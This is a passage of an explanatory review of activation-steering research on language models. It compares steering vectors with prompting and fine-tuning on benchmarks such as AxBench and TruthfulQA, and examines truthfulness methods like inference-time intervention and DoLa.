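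In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave twelve methods the same test. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and edited each at two layers. For each of the four settings, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of labels for SAE features. The model had to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an ordinary request.

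For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote another 72 in its usual way. The researchers computed the difference-of-means vector from both sets but trained the fine-tuning methods only on the answers with the concept. For the prompting method, a language model turned the concept's description into an instruction, which the researchers placed before the user's request.

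A judge model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for responding to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f), or 0 if any of them is 0.

An answer that gets 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the other criteria scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the bridge scores 0, and so does one that just repeats "bridge". For each steering vector, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests, kept the best strength and scored it on five other requests.

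| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 |
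| Zou and colleagues' reading vector | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of the concept answers | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| Trained vector with a fixed training strength | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored nearly four times as high as difference of means, the standard way to make a steering vector. Prompting only tied with LoReFT on the smaller model, but its score rose far more than any other method's on the larger model, while the score for difference of means did not rise.

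LoReFT also edits activations, and it came second, ahead of LoRA, so these results don't count against editing activations in general. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which adds a single direction, as a steering vector does. It finds that direction by gradient descent, training it both to recognise the concept in a text and to produce it. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference of means. But gradient descent also produced the vector in the last row, so training alone doesn't guarantee a good score.

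Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods recognise a concept in a text. They measured the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Difference of means scored 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, both slightly better than prompting at 0.929. But the probe's direction was nearly useless for steering, which matches what Zou and colleagues found with logistic regression. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their recognition score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

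*AxBench* favours prompting in one respect. It supplies a written description of every concept, so a prompt can state exactly what the judge will look for. A customer's writing style would be harder to describe, as would the abilities that Turner and colleagues think no prompt can reach. The test also measures whether a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, appears in an answer, and including the concept doesn't make the answer more accurate.

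### What a stronger style costs

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, and measured accuracy as well as style. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, finds the SAE features that distinguish them and sets new values for those features. Sprejer and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 171 MMLU questions in each of 14 styles. GPT-4o mini graded the style and coherence of the answers out of 5.

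| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No request for a style | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B | No request for a style | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

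Each row covers 14 × 171 = 2,394 answers. On the 8B model, about 1,585 were correct with the prompt and about 1,108 with Auto Steer. Auto Steer raised the style score by 0.36 but produced about 477 fewer correct answers, a loss of about 5.6 percentage points of accuracy for each 0.1-point gain in style score.

On the 8B model, combining the prompt with Auto Steer gave better results than Auto Steer alone in all three columns, so there is no good reason to use Auto Steer alone there. The choice is between the prompt, which keeps accuracy high, and the combination, which changes the style more. Both are on the trade-off frontier, meaning that no other option beats them on both measures. On the 70B model, all three methods are on the frontier. Adding Auto Steer to the prompt lowers accuracy by 7.9 points and improves style by about 0.2 points. Then dropping the prompt lowers accuracy by another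 5.6 points for roughly the same gain in style.

The prompt looks good here partly because it had so little effect, raising the 70B model's style score by only 0.02. A more forceful prompt might have changed the style more but lowered accuracy somewhat. The averages also include styles such as "professional", on which both models scored 4.9 without prompting or steering. Accuracy fell most with styles that don't suit an exam. Steering the 8B model to be "educational and accessible" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about chance for four options, while steering it to be "concise and direct" left it at 60.8%.

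Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from broken formatting rather than lost knowledge. They also tested only the default strength, and a weaker edit might have done much less damage.

### How far a vector can go

Changing the strength of a steering vector moves it along its own trade-off curve. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) traced these curves for contrastive activation addition, using Panickssery and colleagues' seven behaviours and four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering had the most effect, tried a range of strengths there, and measured the change in accuracy on a science exam, a test of common sense and MMLU.

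A small change in accuracy can be luck, so Raj used the pessimistic end of each 95% confidence interval. For a given strength α, let

C(α) = the lowest of the three pessimistic changes in accuracy.

With a budget of ε, a strength α is acceptable if C(α) ≥ −ε. The frontier point for that budget is the acceptable strength that changes the behaviour most. It can be zero, which leaves the model unchanged. Raj then fixed all the settings and repeated the measurements on new questions.

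Testing seven behaviours in two directions on four models gave 56 cases. With a budget of one percentage point, only 24 cases had an acceptable edit, and only 9 of those passed on the new questions. With three points, 55 had an acceptable edit and 40 passed. With five points, all 56 had an acceptable edit and 43 passed.

The one-point result probably makes steering look worse than it is. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 75 of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The average loss is zero, with a standard error of √75 / 1,500, or about 0.6 percentage points. The confidence interval then extends to a loss of 1.1 points, so a harmless edit would exceed the one-point limit.

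The change in behaviour was much more dependable. The chosen edits moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions Raj used to select them and 12.4 on new ones. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Preserving the model's other abilities was harder, and the budget protected only the abilities it covered. Edits that fit the three-point budget cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average loss is worrying for anyone who wants a more capable model.

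The vectors were also less dependable when the models wrote freely. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. For hallucination, the score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Based on the multiple-choice results, a developer would have expected one direction to reduce hallucination.

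Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found similar problems in summaries of news, conversations and scientific papers. They steered thirteen models for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. At strengths above 2, the models began to invent facts that fitted the requested sentiment, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering on small models and about equal control on large ones.

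### Predicting which vectors will work

Averages hide large differences between concepts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. It also cites Brumley and colleagues' finding that function vectors, which encode a task rather than a trait, work better for some kinds of task than others. If nobody can tell in advance which concepts will work, any new vector may fail.

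Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the examples used to make a vector. They built vectors from 38 datasets on six models and measured how steadily the model's preference for the target answer rose with the strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

|v|² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative ones).

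Here v is the difference of means. The ratio is high when the two sets are far apart and each is tightly clustered. In the film-review example, v was (2, 0, 1), so |v|² = 5. The glowing reviews, (3, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 2), vary only in the second number, with a variance of 1. The sour ones, (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), vary only in the first, also with a variance of 1. The ratio is 5 / (1 + 1) = 2.5.

The second-best predictor, which Braun had also identified, was how closely each pair's difference matches the direction of v. The first glowing review minus the first sour one is (3, −1, 1), and the second pair gives (1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarities with v are 0.94 and 0.77, where 1 means the same direction, so the average is about 0.86.

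Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for a little over half the variation. The correlation fell only to 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The evidence comes entirely from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether a vector with a high ratio also produces good prose.

There are two explanations for a low ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known true direction and found that the ratio closely matched how near the averaged vector came to that direction. If real models are similar, a vector with a low ratio is far from the true direction, and cleaner examples might help. Braun thinks that some behaviours have no single direction that represents them well, in which case no set of examples will produce a good vector. He tested seven ways of writing the training prompts,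 and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, which fits his explanation somewhat better.

The choice of layer matters too, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to choose one that takes little compute. The method takes activations from an earlier layer, uses the model's final step to turn them into a probability for every token, and counts how often the correct answer gets the highest probability. If it never does, adding a difference of means at that layer is unlikely to work, even if a more complicated probe can find the information there.

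Across 24 pairs of simple concepts on five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the best steering effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, continents scored 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering barely changed the probability. Billa suggests skipping concepts that score below 0.05 and expecting some success above 0.1. Part of the correlation comes from the many concepts that score near zero and can't be steered. Among concepts that score above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on two of the smaller models.

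Researchers often steer at the middle layer by habit. Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B say that London landmarks are in Paris. An edit at layer 13 of 26 had no effect, but with an edit at layer 22, the model wrote that Big Ben is in "the heart of Paris, France". Raj, however, found that behaviours such as sycophancy steered best between about a third and half of the way through three of four models, and about two-thirds of the way through the fourth. Steering at late layers probably works better for one-word facts, which Billa mainly tested, but not for general traits.

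These checks could save someone from searching hundreds of settings for a vector that won't work at any of them. They are less informative about side effects. Raj found that the angle between two behaviours' vectors only weakly predicted how steering one would affect the other (a rank correlation of 0.29), so combinations of trait vectors still need testing.

### Better-trained vectors

Defenders of steering can reply that *AxBench* mostly shows the weakness of crude vectors. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how vectors are trained and used. They learn the strength and direction together by gradient descent, which removes the need to search for a strength for each concept. They also apply the edit to only four tokens, at the beginning and end of the prompt, instead of to every token the model reads or writes. Later tokens pick up the effect through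 attention.

When the strength α is learned, the size of the edit αv should stay reasonable however many numbers the vector v contains. If v has n entries that start at about 1/√n, then α should start at about √n. Gemma-2-2B has activations of 2,304 numbers, so the entries of v start at roughly 1/48 and α at roughly 48, each multiplied by a constant that Bao and colleagues tune once for each layer. The learning rates for α and v also need to be balanced, or nearly all the learning would happen in one of them. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure of the vector that came last in *AxBench* to its strength being fixed at 1 during training.

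They also tried two training objectives. The first raises the probability of answers that contain the concept. The second, a form of preference training, raises it relative to that of ordinary answers to the same request. The scores below use the *AxBench* scale, with one layer per model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
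| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Trained vector on every token, strength found by search | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Same, strength learned | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Trained vector on four prompt tokens, strength learned | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Same, with the preference objective | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The best vector beats prompting on the smallest and largest models. On Gemma-2-9B, it closes about three-quarters of the gap between difference of means and prompting. Its lead on Qwen is small and was measured on 100 concepts instead of 500, so that result is roughly a tie.

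Bao and colleagues' results support their title's claim of steering without sacrifice only in comparison with older vectors. On a short version of GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B solved 93.0% of the problems without steering, 88.6% with a prompt that asked for the concept, 66.8% with the best four-token vector and 4.2% with the matching vector on every token. The figures for Qwen, in the same order, were 97.0%, 93.4%, 79.2% and 6.9%. Editing fewer tokens prevented a collapse in accuracy, but a user who needs correct arithmetic would still do better with the prompt.

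The prompts in this maths test were about 1,000 tokens long, and the four-token vector was also worse than prompting at getting the concept into good answers. It scored 1.08 on Qwen, against 1.47 for prompting, and 0.58 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.33. In a smaller set of concepts that Bao and colleagues used for development, requests averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up a sizeable part of each. The vector's lead over prompting may not hold in the long conversations that real assistants have.

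SAE features have done better since *AxBench*. Wu and colleagues admitted that the automatic labels often described single words and missed more abstract ideas, which put the features at a disadvantage. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report scores close to LoRA's when they choose and label features with a supervised procedure. Bao and colleagues cite a result by Arad and colleagues in which better feature selection raised the SAE score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.191 to 0.546 at the same layer. LoRA scored 0.602 there and the prompt 1.075, so better selection closed most of the gap with LoRA but left SAEs with about half the prompt's score.

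The most successful of these replies also lose some of steering's original advantages. Bao and colleagues' vectors are still tiny and easy to remove, but they need good example answers and training through the model, as LoRA does. Vectors made in minutes from a few contrasting sentences still perform far worse than prompts, which take even less time to write.

Steering vectors do have an advantage when the user's instructions conflict with the developer's. When Bao and colleagues added requests to avoid the target concept, prompting was the least resistant method. Vectors applied to every token were the most resistant, but these were the vectors that ruined the model's arithmetic.

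A developer can also use a vector alongside a prompt. In Braun and colleagues' tests on summaries, the combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate steering strengths. With a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 changed the sentiment of Gemma 3 12B's output as much as a strength of about 1.5 did with the vector alone.

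## Whether truthfulness steering makes answers more accurate

Most of the edits described so far target style, topic or conduct, and at best they lose little accuracy. Truthfulness steering aims to raise accuracy, and most of the evidence for it comes from a single test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). The test has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Humans answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model of the time answered 58% truthfully.

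Researchers score the test in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they check whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. In the open-ended version, the model writes a reply, and judge models decide whether it is true and whether it is informative. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to judge truth, and it matched human verdicts 90–96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training. "I have no comment" counts as true even though it is uninformative, so researchers usually report a combined score, the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

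### Inference-time intervention, step by step

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) started from a gap between two measurements of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023. A probe on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model wrote true answers. They concluded that the model often "knows" an answer it does not give. The gap somewhat overstates this, because guessing alone would make the probe right half the time, which is not true of a model writing its own answer.

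Li and colleagues' method, inference-time intervention (ITI), edits the outputs of individual attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all, and each head produces 128 numbers per token. Li and colleagues paired every TruthfulQA question with each of its listed answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs. They ran the pairs through the model, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a separate linear probe for every head on four-fifths of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, many probes did no better than chance, while the best, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time.

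They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept only the top K. For each of these, they took the difference of means between the head's outputs on true and false answers and scaled it to length 1, which gives a direction θ. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. While the model writes, the edit changes the output x of each selected head to

x′ = x + ασθ

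and repeats this for every new token. The factor σ makes the push proportional to how much each head normally varies. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the head's output moves 3 units along θ.

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 by trying many combinations. A shift of 15 standard deviations puts a head far outside its usual range, but the method doesn't edit the other 976 heads. Editing only the selected heads gave a combined score of 42.3%, while editing all of them gave at most 35.4%. The choice of direction also mattered, as the probe's own weights reached only 34.8% and random directions 31.2%. The probe's low score fits the poor results that Zou and colleagues and *AxBench* had with probe directions.

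Because α, σ and θ are all fixed, the edit amounts to adding one constant vector per layer. If Q is the matrix that carries a head's output back into the residual stream, the vector for a layer is

b = α × (sum of Qσθ over the layer's selected heads).

An engineer can store b as the layer's bias, a constant that many networks already add to a layer's output. The edited model then needs almost no extra computation and runs in software that doesn't support steering. However, the engineer can no longer switch steering off for a particular request.

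### What the 2023 scores measured

The main comparison gave every method the same 5% of TruthfulQA, about 41 questions. All the figures are percentages for LLaMA-7B.

| Method | Combined score | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
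| Worked examples and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

ITI did better than fine-tuning but worse than putting the same questions and their answers in the prompt. ITI barely changed multiple-choice accuracy, while the prompted examples raised it by nearly 7 points. This may be because ITI mainly changed the kind of reply the model began to write, such as a cautious one, and had little effect on which of two specific claims the model assigned a higher probability.

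The best-known result concerns Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues used half of the questions to build the edit and the other half to score it, then swapped the halves. The abstract reports that ITI raised Alpaca's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%, but these scores combine truthfulness with informativeness. The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The two measures barely differ because about 98% of the steered model's answers were still informative.

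The two gains differ much more for Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA. ITI raised its share of true answers by 33 points, from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its combined score by only 22.5 points, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers shows that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. If all the uninformative answers counted as true, about 9 of the 33 points came from replies such as "I have no comment" and the other 24 from answers that told the user something. On that assumption, the truth score alone overstates the gain in true, informative answers by more than a third.

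The edit also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity, calculated from the losses that Li and colleagues report, rose from about 9 to 12 for LLaMA-7B and from 14 to 29 for Vicuna.

Li and colleagues tested whether the directions were related to truth beyond TruthfulQA by applying them unchanged to three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. On the first two, the model only had to prefer the true answer to a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so the steered model's 51.3% on Natural Questions is about chance. The gain on MMLU is more impressive, though Li and colleagues think it may reflect the similarity between MMLU's format and TruthfulQA's.

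### Contrasting early and late layers

Other language researchers soon took up the same benchmark. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, left the activations alone and changed how the program turns them into a next token. Their method applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer as well as the last one, which gives two sets of probabilities for the next token. It then scores each token by

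log(probability at the last layer / probability at the earlier layer).

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. It gives Seattle a probability of 40% at the earlier layer and 45% at the last layer, and gives Olympia 5% and then 35%. Ordinary decoding would choose Seattle, but DoLa chooses Olympia because its probability grew by a factor of 7, while Seattle's grew by a factor of only 1.1. The idea is that later layers add factual knowledge to guesses that only sound right. For each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It also rules out any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, since an absurd word could otherwise be chosen just because its probability grew from almost zero.

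On LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 26.9% to 40.8%, slightly below the 43.5% that Chuang and colleagues list for ITI. DoLa needs no labelled examples beyond those used to choose a range of layers. Their results for LLaMA-33B show again why the truth score can mislead. The unedited model declined to answer 38.1% of the questions, and with DoLa it declined 8.2%. As a result, its share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while its share of true and informative answers rose from 31.7% to 49.1%.

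Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa only on the first LLaMA family. *Steering off Course* repeated the multiple-choice test on ten models and found an error in the original scores. The original calculation skipped the step that turns DoLa's log ratios into log probabilities by rescaling them so that the probabilities sum to one. Without that step, adding up the ratios over a whole answer can favour or penalise it for its length. In the table, "ranked first" is the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the correct answer, and "weight on true answers" is the percentage of its total probability that went to true answers.

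| Model | Ranked first, normal | Ranked first, DoLa | Weight on true answers, normal | Weight on true answers, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, original calculation | 26 | 32 | 41 | 64 |
| LLaMA 7B, corrected | 26 | 32 | 41 | 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 37 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 49 | 49 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 63 | 46 |

The correction halves LLaMA 7B's gain in the last column. Only Pythia, another early model, improved about as much, and the two Qwen models got worse. *Steering off Course* offers a likely explanation. In the models it examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stay low through the early layers and then jump at the same layer, so the early layers provide little information for telling them apart. The retest left out open-ended answers because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 judge, so DoLa's gains on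 those answers remain untested on newer models.

### Edits that depend on the question

Like other fixed edits, ITI steers every answer with the same strength, and *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that this can turn right answers into wrong ones. The paper's method uses probes to monitor each answer as the model writes it, adjusts the steering strength accordingly and leaves correct answers alone. It outperformed ITI and several conditional methods on TruthfulQA. *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a separate network to compute a new correction vector for each question.

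TruthX (2024) trains autoencoders to represent truthfulness separately from the rest of an activation, then edits the activation within that representation. It raised Llama-2-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 34.6% to 54.2%, a far larger gain than ITI achieved on any model in its original tests. But TruthX needs two autoencoders for every layer, which makes it much larger than a steering vector. It also needs tuning. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) reused TruthX with the settings its developers had found best for this test, which were ten edited layers and a strength of 4.5.

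More recent papers also report gains. *REAL* (2025) improves how heads are chosen for ITI and raises the combined score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 14.8% to 32.1%. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to compute the edits and reports a combined score about 17% higher on Llama-3-8B, with over 96% of answers still informative. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into weight changes across many components. It reports a better balance than three alternatives between truthfulness and scores on maths, coding and common sense.

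These numbers are hard to compare because the papers used different judges. *REAL* used GPT-5 mini, which rated 26% of the unedited model's answers and 40% of the steered model's answers as informative. *Local Linearity* used two small models trained to judge TruthfulQA answers. Differences of this size may come as much from the judge as from the steering.

### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

A model can do well on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without knowing the facts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), by Alex Turner, lead author of the Activation Addition paper, showed that two test-taking tricks could in theory reach 79.6% with the question hidden. One trick is to discard any option that implies another. If two of the four options for a song's meaning are slightly different wordings of the claim that it is about marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. The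 other is to pick the odd one out, since the false options often repeat one misconception. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when Turner had it apply the tricks without seeing the questions, compared with 60% for GPT-4 at its release with the questions visible.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They think past results are probably still valid, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the full list, which would be odd if the extra options had been giving the answer away. They also point out that the original method scored each answer's probability separately. Li et al. and Chuang et al. used that method, so their models were never shown the options side by side and could not pick the odd one out.

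The new version has its own weaknesses. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, trained on the answer options alone, chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing a question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy using a logistic regression on six crude features of an answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length and how often words repeat. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project's website, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

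This matters more for steering than the odd-one-out trick does, because ITI's directions can pick up any such pattern, as the film-review vector picked up formality. Part of the "truth" direction may just be a tendency to begin with "No". That would raise the TruthfulQA score, because "no" is often the right reply to a question based on a misconception, but it would help much less with a question such as when a shop opens. The transfer to MMLU suggests that the vector does more than this, but the TruthfulQA score alone doesn't show how much more.

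Namjoo and colleagues partly fix this with a program that repeatedly removes the question whose two answers best fit the misleading pattern and retrains the classifier, until the classifier does barely better than chance. The program then restores any question it can without bringing the pattern back. This leaves 476 of 790 questions, on which the six features give 52.2% accuracy and the ranking of 14 models stays mostly the same. A steering gain on these questions would be more convincing than one on the full set.

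### Google DeepMind's trial on Gemini

Nearly all of these studies used small open models. In 2025, Turner and Mark Kurzeja described trying steering on Gemini 1.5, a commercial model, at Google DeepMind. They hoped it would make Gemini more factual and outperform prompting or fine-tuning. Contrastive activation addition did not seem to carry over from the previous Gemini, so they used gradient descent on 256 TruthfulQA questions to train a vector that favoured correct multiple-choice answers over incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy on the original multiple-choice test, in per cent.

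| Method | First version of Gemini 1.5 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 74.6 | 75 |
| 256 worked examples in the prompt | 78.8 | 95 |
| Steering vector | about 91 | 92.6 |
| LoRA | about 92 | at least 95 |
| LoRA and steering vector | 93.3 | no further gain |

With the first version, the steering vector did far better than worked examples and nearly as well as LoRA. One training step on one question raised accuracy by over 10 points. Judges preferred the steered model's open-ended answers 56.6% of the time, and an internal client chose steering over a system prompt.

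Most of these advantages disappeared when Google updated the model. The vector still raised accuracy by nearly 18 points, to 92.6%, but prompting reached 95%. That difference is about six of the 256 validation questions and may be due to chance, but even a tie would leave little reason to steer. The vector also made open-ended answers slightly worse, which Turner and Kurzeja confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind. The client switched to the system prompt. LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples, which weakened the claim that steering needs less data.

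Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version had been poor at learning from examples in its prompt. Steering looked good there because prompting with examples worked unusually badly, and its advantage disappeared with a better-trained model. This would be expected if steering brings out what a model already knows. If the same holds for other models, results on LLaMA-7B are weak evidence about current ones.

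The trial also gave little evidence that steering improves accuracy more broadly. The vector trained on one question raised the TruthfulQA score by 10.5 points but lowered MMLU by 1.0 and Natural Questions by 0.7. Reversed correct and incorrect labels in a data file caused an apparent rise from 25% to 56% on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up answers. Turner called the outcome largely negative and credited Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the password-locked models, with having been more sceptical than he was.

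### Accuracy on other questions

Steering can raise accuracy on tests unrelated to misconceptions, at least when researchers build the edit from examples of the same task. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that ITI and similar methods still edit too much, because the numbers within one head have different effects. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 2-7B-Chat scored 70.5% unedited, 71.6% with ITI applied to one head, and 74.5% with a change to just one of that head's 128 numbers. The researchers picked that number after trying 32, so some of its lead is probably luck, but changing other numbers in the same head lowered the score.

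Their method, AUSteer, looks for individual numbers that matter. For each one, it compares matched pairs of correct and incorrect answers and counts how often the number is higher for the correct one. A number that is higher in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9, and so does one that is lower in 90 of 100. The method keeps at most 100 top scorers in the whole model and changes each by

x′ = x + γx

where γ is the score times an overall strength, with a minus sign for numbers that tend to be lower for correct answers. The push therefore grows and shrinks with the activation, whereas ITI always adds the same amount. The table gives average accuracy over three common-sense tests and two sets of maths problems.

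| Model | No edit | ITI | AUSteer on attention | AUSteer on feedforward parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

These gains are modest but fairly consistent, and they include a 2025 model. But about 70% of Gemma's best average gain comes from one test, COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. Its accuracy on that test rose from 77.4% to 97.6%. Feng and colleagues marked the common-sense answers by exact match, so a model could lose points for phrasing a correct answer the wrong way, and steering may have fixed some of the phrasing. Phrasing is a harder way to explain the maths results, such as Qwen3-8B's rise from 68.7% to 76.3% on one set of word problems. The main comparison includes only other steering methods, so it doesn't show whether a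 few worked examples in the prompt would have done as well.

A general direction for truth seems harder to use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated directions specific to one kind of truth from a direction shared by all kinds, and steered Llama-8B along each. Most of the specific directions widened the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, but the shared one narrowed it. The effect was largest where the model was already confident. Steering mostly widened the gap on questions the model already answered correctly, and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

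Businesses often put documents in the prompt and want the model to rely on them for facts. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) tested edits meant to make models do this. All of them improved accuracy when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training, and most only slightly lowered scores on MMLU and maths problems. But when the document was irrelevant or misleading, every method made the model significantly less accurate than it was without steering. A firm whose search tool sometimes retrieves the wrong page could therefore get more wrong answers, even from an edit that had passed the usual checks of general ability.

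## Whether a vector can replace examples or instructions in the prompt

Worked examples in the prompt scored higher than truthfulness steering on both LLaMA-7B and the second version of Gemini 1.5, but the model has to process them with every new question. If the examples leave a compact trace in the activations, a program could save that trace once and insert it when needed. The same might work for a written instruction, such as "answer in JSON".

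### What worked examples leave behind

Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will usually continue with "Yellow". It works out from the two examples that the task is to name colours, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) examines whether the model first condenses the examples into a single activation, the task vector, and then applies it to the new input.

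To find out, they had to rule out two other explanations. The activation at the last arrow might already contain information about corn, and later layers might get information from the examples through attention. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy question, "Plum →", and saved the activation at the last arrow after a certain layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved one. After that layer, the model has only the word "Corn" and the saved vector, so if it still answers "Yellow", the vector must contain the task.

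Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the opposite of a word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No examples | Inserted vector | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33 | 74 | 70 |
| LLaMA 13B | 19 | 74 | 80 |
| LLaMA 30B | 37 | 76 | 82 |

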